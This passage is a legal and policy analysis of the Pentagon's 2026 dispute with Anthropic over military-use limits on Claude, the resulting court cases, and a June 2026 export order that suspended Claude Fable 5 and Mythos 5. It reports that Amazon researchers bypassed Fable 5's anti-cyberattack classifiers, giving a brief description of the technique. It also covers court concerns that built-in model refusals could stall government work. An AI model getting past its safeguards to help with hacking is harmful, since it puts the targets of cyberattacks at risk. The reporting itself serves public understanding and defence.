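An attack that meets both conditions is still unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A data center employs few people, so a strike at night might kill nobody. But it may also hold a hospital's records or process a city's payments, and lawyers disagree about whether losing data or a service counts as damage in this calculation. If it does not, the law gives civilians little protection from the main harm such an attack causes.

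The attacker must also do everything feasible to verify the target, which is very difficult from outside. Even Microsoft could not say what Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers, so Iran would have needed good intelligence to know what was running in a building in Bahrain. A general suspicion that Amazon serves the Pentagon would not be enough, just as an old label was not in Minab.

Governments can lower the risk by keeping military work off shared servers. Article 58 of the protocol requires states to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks as far as they can, including by keeping military objectives away from densely populated areas. Dedicated military data centers would fit that rule, and the Pentagon already keeps its classified work on separate systems. But in a crisis, renting spare capacity from a commercial cloud is the quickest way to get more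 computing power, as Israel found in October 2023, and every civilian customer in the same building then shares the risk.

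## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon began trying to remove the last limits on Claude several months before the war with Iran. The dispute was over two bans in Anthropic's usage policy, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic kept them, and the government responded by trying to bar the company from federal work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether it could legally do so.

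### Talks over GenAI.mil

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models. The Pentagon required Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". An August 2026 judgment by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed account of the talks. The court found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not two of them.

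Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft clauses from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

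The Pentagon's best evidence that the limits could hinder it comes from a December 4 meeting. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The District Court treated this as an offer to be flexible. An officer with minutes to stop a missile would be unlikely to see it that way, and Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

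### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wanted new models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

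The order made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would have given every other supplier a reason to ask for one. The 30-day target would also give the Pentagon and its cloud providers less than a month to test each new version.

By then both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the public argument.

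### The ultimatum and the directives

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

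Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential. The District Court took the contradiction as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. A more charitable reading is that Hegseth wanted to stop depending on a supplier whose terms he could not accept, and that either measure would have achieved this. This would explain the ultimatum, but not the later claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, because a government that suspected this would not force the company to keep supplying the army.

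Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump responded the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. In a Truth Social post, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and said the government would never do business with the company again. But he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out the technology, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

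A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this second order.

Agencies obeyed within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the government, suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon followed. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in place, could cost it several billion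 dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The March designations

The paperwork for the designation came after the United States attacked Iran on February 28. On March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's post, Michael completed a four-page memorandum explaining the risk, although he was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. He added that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press, and that during active operations its leaders had questioned how the military was using their technology.

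Hegseth made two formal determinations on March 3, under two statutes. Anthropic received notices of both on March 4, but it told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive one of the actual determinations until March 19 (Anthropic, 2026). By March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September.

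The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." The government also stayed interested in Anthropic's other work. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### What the other suppliers accepted

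In July 2025 the Pentagon had given Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreements worth up to $200 million each, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil. All three later accepted some version of "any lawful use" for classified work, though their contracts were not all the same.

OpenAI announced its deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The published terms leave OpenAI in charge of hosting and safety software. They also forbid using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

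These terms resemble Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI's clause on autonomous warfare would loosen if the Pentagon loosened its policy, while Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same. But OpenAI's safety software lets it see more of how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic can, since Anthropic has no view of the Pentagon's prompts. OpenAI's looser terms may therefore protect people more than a strict rule that the supplier cannot monitor.

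In an internal memorandum that The Information published in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The phrase is unfair if the software can block a request, but outsiders cannot check how it performs on a classified system.

Less is public about the other contracts. xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified systems in February without comparable limits. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Reportedly, its contract states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful decision. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

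Anthropic's refusal therefore covered only its own product, as Qwest's had in 2001. The refusal delayed the Pentagon but did not stop the military from getting a language model on the terms it wanted. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google still filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

### What the law allows an autonomous weapon to do

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and what counts as "appropriate"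 depends on the weapon and the situation.

A military service that wants such a weapon normally needs approval from under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff twice, before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that operators can switch it off. Several kinds of system are exempt from this review, including defensive guns that fire automatically at missiles approaching a ship while a person supervises.

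The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though lawyers must still examine the weapon. Such a need is most likely to arise in a war, so the review is easiest to waive when officers are under the most pressure to use an untested system. The 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress. This makes them harder to issue quietly, but Congress does not have to approve them.

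If the Navy wanted Claude to pick targets for a group of drones that had lost contact with their operators, Anthropic's policy would forbid it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Navy would need the two senior approvals, or a waiver and a legal review. The secretary could also rewrite the directive, because it is department policy, not a statute. OpenAI's clause would then apply only as far as the new policy did.

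Neither the directive nor Anthropic's ban covers software that only ranks targets for an officer, even if the officer approves its suggestions almost automatically.

Congress could replace the policy with a law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would require human authorization before an autonomous weapon kills and would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Congress usually passes such rules as part of the annual defense authorization act, but it had not finished the 2027 act as of early December. Until it does, the executive branch can change the main limits on these weapons without a vote.

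### What the law allows in surveillance

The word "lawful" restricts surveillance even less. Agencies already buy commercial data without a warrant, and no statute clearly forbids them from using a language model to combine it into a profile of each person in a city. An official who did this might breach Anthropic's ban while complying with a contract for "any lawful use".

On a classified network, a supplier that has promised to support any lawful use would usually have to take the government's word for what the law permits. The telephone companies that helped the NSA after September 11 were in much the same position.

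The Pentagon can fairly reply that a company's lawyers have no better claim to interpret surveillance law, and that "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. Analysts who study a foreign spy network's messages will inevitably collect some from Americans. If the contract does not define how many are too many, a supplier could object to an operation that Congress and the courts have approved.

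### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that statute in San Francisco, together with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The second statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review action under it.

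On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, 27 days after the first of them. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
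| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same first two, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Notice to the supplier | Required in advance by the Constitution, unless the matter is urgent | Required in advance by the statute, unless the matter is urgent |
| Claude's past refusals | An agency using the commercial version, a problem since largely solved | Proof that built-in restrictions can stop government work |
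| Anthropic's question about an operation | The company took no action and confirmed it had no objection | It left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts disagreed partly because the statutes they applied are worded differently. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different, and stubbornness does not make an American supplier an adversary. The statute before the appeals court was broader. Its phrase "any person" includes a friendly company, and "manipulate" does not obviously require hostility.

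But the courts also read similar facts differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. By the summer, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off in battle and instead argued that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this and pointed out that any supplier of such software could do the same.

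The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, worried that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, as the company openly admits. In their view, it was enough that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse an order at a bad moment, even if the Pentagon suspected no secret plot, given that a dispute had already shown that the two sides read the contract differently.

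That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every leading developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also runs its own safety software on the Pentagon's cloud. If built-in refusals are enough to create a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could probably find one at nearly any AI company it had a dispute with. As a further check, the statute requires an agency head to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

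Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any such measure under section 3252, which has the same requirement. Critics of the designation argued in Lawfare that the government needs no extraordinary power to end its dealings with a vendor and could simply have stopped buying.

The Pentagon answered that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from other companies' products. This is a real difficulty, because Palantir had built Claude into Maven. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can also exclude a subcontractor. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so they might not have covered every use of Claude.

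Lin also based her judgment on procedural grounds. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael held a different post. Hegseth's letters to Congress also left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's broader arguments, that Trump had violated the separation of powers by ordering agencies to stop using its technology. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order, mainly because it punished protected speech and gave the company no chance to respond.

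The two rulings are compatible, and neither requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. Under the 2018 act, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. It may not rely on the section 3252 designation or forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The weight of an active war

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the court considered the case. On April 8 the court refused, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the order,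 and Metz (2026) covered the decision for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). The order was an interim decision, though, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who took part in it, later voted for Anthropic.

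Lin also accepted that national security deserves deference, but she asked how the measures served it. Her March injunction had left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers at any time, and after five months the government had not shown that the injunction harmed security.

The Pentagon's conduct in the war partly supports both courts. It kept using Claude against Iran, which suggests that commanders needed a gradual change and that judges were right to be careful about interfering. But Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to supply Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. If Claude was safe enough to use in a war, it is hard to see why the Pentagon had no time to hear the company before acting.

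The final opinion in September relied less on the emergency and more on who should judge risk. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance competing dangers (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Just Security partly agrees. It argues that courts should defer if the Pentagon concludes that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but have much less reason to do so if the Pentagon uses a security label to punish a company for its advocacy. The two courts disagreed about which of these had happened.

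### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson dissented from the September ruling. JBizNews' *Appeals Court Judge Slams Pentagon’s Anthropic Blacklisting as ‘Spectacular Overreach’* reports that at the May 19 hearing she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits a "not", since the argument as written would contradict her remarks at the hearing and support the majority.

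The Pentagon had meanwhile reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). The court decided the two petitions together.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute, and argues that Congress's words point to different threats from the one the Pentagon described. This criticism has some merit, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges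 often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it.

CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Outsiders filed fifteen briefs backing Anthropic and one backing the Pentagon. Those backing Anthropic included one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

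The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. The exclusion remains in force unless the court changes it.

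### The case for control by elected officials

Voters can remove a president and, through Congress, change the law of war and surveillance, but they cannot remove Dario Amodei. If a company may decide which lawful operations its software supports, it gains some influence over national defense without being accountable to the public for the outcome. That influence grows as the military comes to depend on the software, as it did on Claude in Maven.

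Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the only outside brief for the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product. If five suppliers each set their own prohibitions, an officer might need legal advice to choose which chatbot to use. Even a limit that never blocks an operation can delay one while people argue about what it means.

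This argument gives the Pentagon strong grounds for refusing to buy a product with conditions, but it is a weaker justification for what the government did next. Amodei had offered to help replace Claude, so Anthropic's limits gave it a veto only over the use of its own model, not over the war. Democratic control also includes Congress, which wrote conditions into both supply chain statutes. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business went beyond anything Congress had authorized.

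### The case for a supplier's right to decline

Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails. If its engineers think the model will sometimes mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, the company has good reason not to sell it for firing weapons without human approval. The government might never have used Claude this way, in which case it gave up little by accepting the limit.

One objection is that armies often exceed a manufacturer's limits. A pilot may overload a helicopter to rescue wounded soldiers, and nobody expects the maker to forbid it. But the people on board take most of that risk, whereas a model that wrongly selects a target may kill civilians who never agreed to the risk. An AI supplier also has less confidence in its product than a helicopter maker does, because nobody can yet fully explain or predict what a large language model will do.

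The reliability argument fits autonomous weapons much better than surveillance. A more capable model would make fewer targeting errors, so Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare should weaken as its products improve. The same improvement would make the model better at watching Americans, which would strengthen the objection to mass surveillance. The limit on surveillance depends mainly on a belief about what a democracy should permit, and it is less obvious why a supplier's belief should count for more than an official's.

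Still, a company may decline a sale whether or not its politics are right. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, so the two sides differ less over the right to refuse than over what consequences may follow. Giving up one contract is an ordinary business decision, but a supplier has much less freedom to refuse if it risks losing every federal customer and every customer that also works for the military. Other companies will notice that risk when they deal with the government.

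The two limits probably need different solutions. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon and a supplier could agree to bar a model from selecting targets until it passes certain tests. No test could settle how much the government should know about its citizens, so that limit belongs in a statute, which would cover every supplier's model and keep the Pentagon from avoiding the limit by changing suppliers.

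## The order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's limits on military use, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Within five hours, Anthropic had cut off every customer from both models. No war or attack prompted the order, and it did not compel Anthropic to do military work or supply the government with anything. But a government that wanted a model for itself in a crisis could begin the same way, by having other users cut off within hours.

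### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

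Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the bypass, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The next day officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei joined three calls with them and argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify withdrawing it (Cai and Haslett, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026).

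The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them running. The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and this time refusal could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Some accounts mistakenly say the 90-minute deadline was in this letter.

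The letter covered every "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept access, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter, nine hours after the phone ultimatum and about a day after Jassy's warning.

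### The dispute over the bypass

Lutnick's letter did not say what the danger was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

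Anthropic responded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It had found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

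Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive, also thought the government's response was disproportionate after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. Her reason was that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. The government could have answered by naming something dangerous that Fable 5 did and other models could not, but it did not do so in the letter.

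Distrust had also built up before Amazon called. In the spring the administration approved a list of 111 organizations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, this was another case in which a security agency wanted a power before the event that led to it.

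### A license requirement for one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this through published rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company it now needs a license and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. BIS had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

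Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign intelligence some factual basis. But that worry is a weak reason for a worldwide ban, since it hardly explains why a Canadian lawyer, for example, should lose access.

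The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer from India opens a controlled chip design in San Francisco and is not a permanent resident of the United States, the law treats the design as exported to India.

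### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling when it stops a foreigner from using a model on Anthropic's servers.

The model's weights fit export law best, because anyone who had them could run a copy. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Anthropic might need some of those employees to repair the safeguards.

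The government might instead control the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so working attack code sent to a user in Moscow could count as technology. This reasoning supports a ban on some answers, but it justifies a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters cannot be trusted to stop those answers, which was in dispute.

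The weakest theory treats access itself as the export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS issued opinions that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not already have that power.

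Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access to a model allows distillation. A rival laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this to Claude. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is possible but laborious. The deemed export rule does not cover the version that runs. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Anthropic itself describes distillation as a practical threat. Even so, a government worried about distillation could limit how many questions each customer asks instead of barring every foreigner.

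Export rules also exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and the essay presents this as a plausible argument for Anthropic. But the company could not comfortably also argue that using a model does not release it, because then selling access to millions of people would not have published it either.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips does not settle the question. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It therefore controls hardware, which export law clearly covers.

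### Informational materials and the customer's lawsuit

The government could try to avoid these problems by relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law at issue in February's tariff ruling. The act covers many kinds of transaction with foreigners, and the Treasury has already used it to stop certain cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment, which is meant to protect the free flow of things like books and films, bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials". According to the Harvard essay, a model's answers arguably qualify. One difficulty is that the exemption traditionally protects material that already exists, whereas a model writes each answer on request.

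Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made this argument when it sued the government on June 23. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its own product on the model (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion told the court that losing the model was eroding its viability as a business. It also argued that the order went beyond the export act, and it invoked the major questions doctrine (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

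No judge ruled on the order. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. Its lawyer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Negotiation probably restored its models sooner than a lawsuit would have, but it also left the government free to send the same kind of letter again.

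Experts disagree about how such a suit would end. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who has analyzed the Defense Production Act, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority at least plausible on its face, and stronger than the basis for the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Bullock has the better argument on access, given what BIS itself has written. A court might still uphold a narrower order covering only the weights or attack code.

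### Review, notice and a voluntary process

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review had preceded the letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself, pointing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the center tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban unless the center changed its assessment.

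On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control. They also asked what standard he had applied and whether he had tested other companies' models against it. The government had published no standard. Anthropic was able to argue its case by phone, but it said officials had described their evidence only verbally.

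Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which promised a voluntary process. The order directs the NSA to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

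The June 12 letter imposed such a requirement on two models without breaking the executive order. Section 3(c) limits only what that part of the order authorizes, and a later section preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. On the scale used for the other cases, the Commerce Department evaded this safeguard, because the text stayed in force while officials used a different statute. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. Anthropic could not have followed the new process more closely, because agencies had until August to design it.

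Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary process. Companies that join also cannot read all of its rules in public. In August the White House had no plans to publish the framework, which reportedly exempts American open-weight models, according to Hess in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). In September more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for its release, Gold reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). By October 13 the White House and leading developers had released a separate voluntary statement of responsibilities, but the framework was still unpublished, according to Conner in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

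### The list of approved users

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on June 26. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 institutions were approved, including government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

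| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | Partners chosen for defensive work |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions approved by the government |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with others to follow in coordination with the government |

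The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about two and a half weeks offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

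OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without receiving a letter. It agreed to let the administration screen users of GPT-5.6, then released the model first to a small group of partners on June 26, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

### Reserving a model for the state

In a war, the government could use the same steps to keep a model for itself. It would send the developer an "is informed" letter, and the developer would shut the model down for everyone if it could not sort its users by nationality. Officials would then approve a list containing only intelligence agencies, military commands and their contractors. This would go further than a priority order because it would cut off everyone else. A presidential memorandum of June 5 already directs security agencies to make the most advanced models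 broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum does not tell them to exclude other users.

The export act covers only foreigners, so a developer that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Nationality checks would reduce the risk of shutting out Americans by accident, but they would also make a ban on foreigners easier to impose and keep in place. American companies would still have to keep their foreign employees away from the model.

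A license also permits a sale but does not require one. Anthropic could have left Mythos 5 offline in June, and its usage policy would still have applied to anyone it chose to serve. A government that wanted military work from an unwilling developer would also need a contract or the power to compel the work. The threat of keeping its models offline might be enough to get the contract, since a company losing revenue every day has a strong reason to accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

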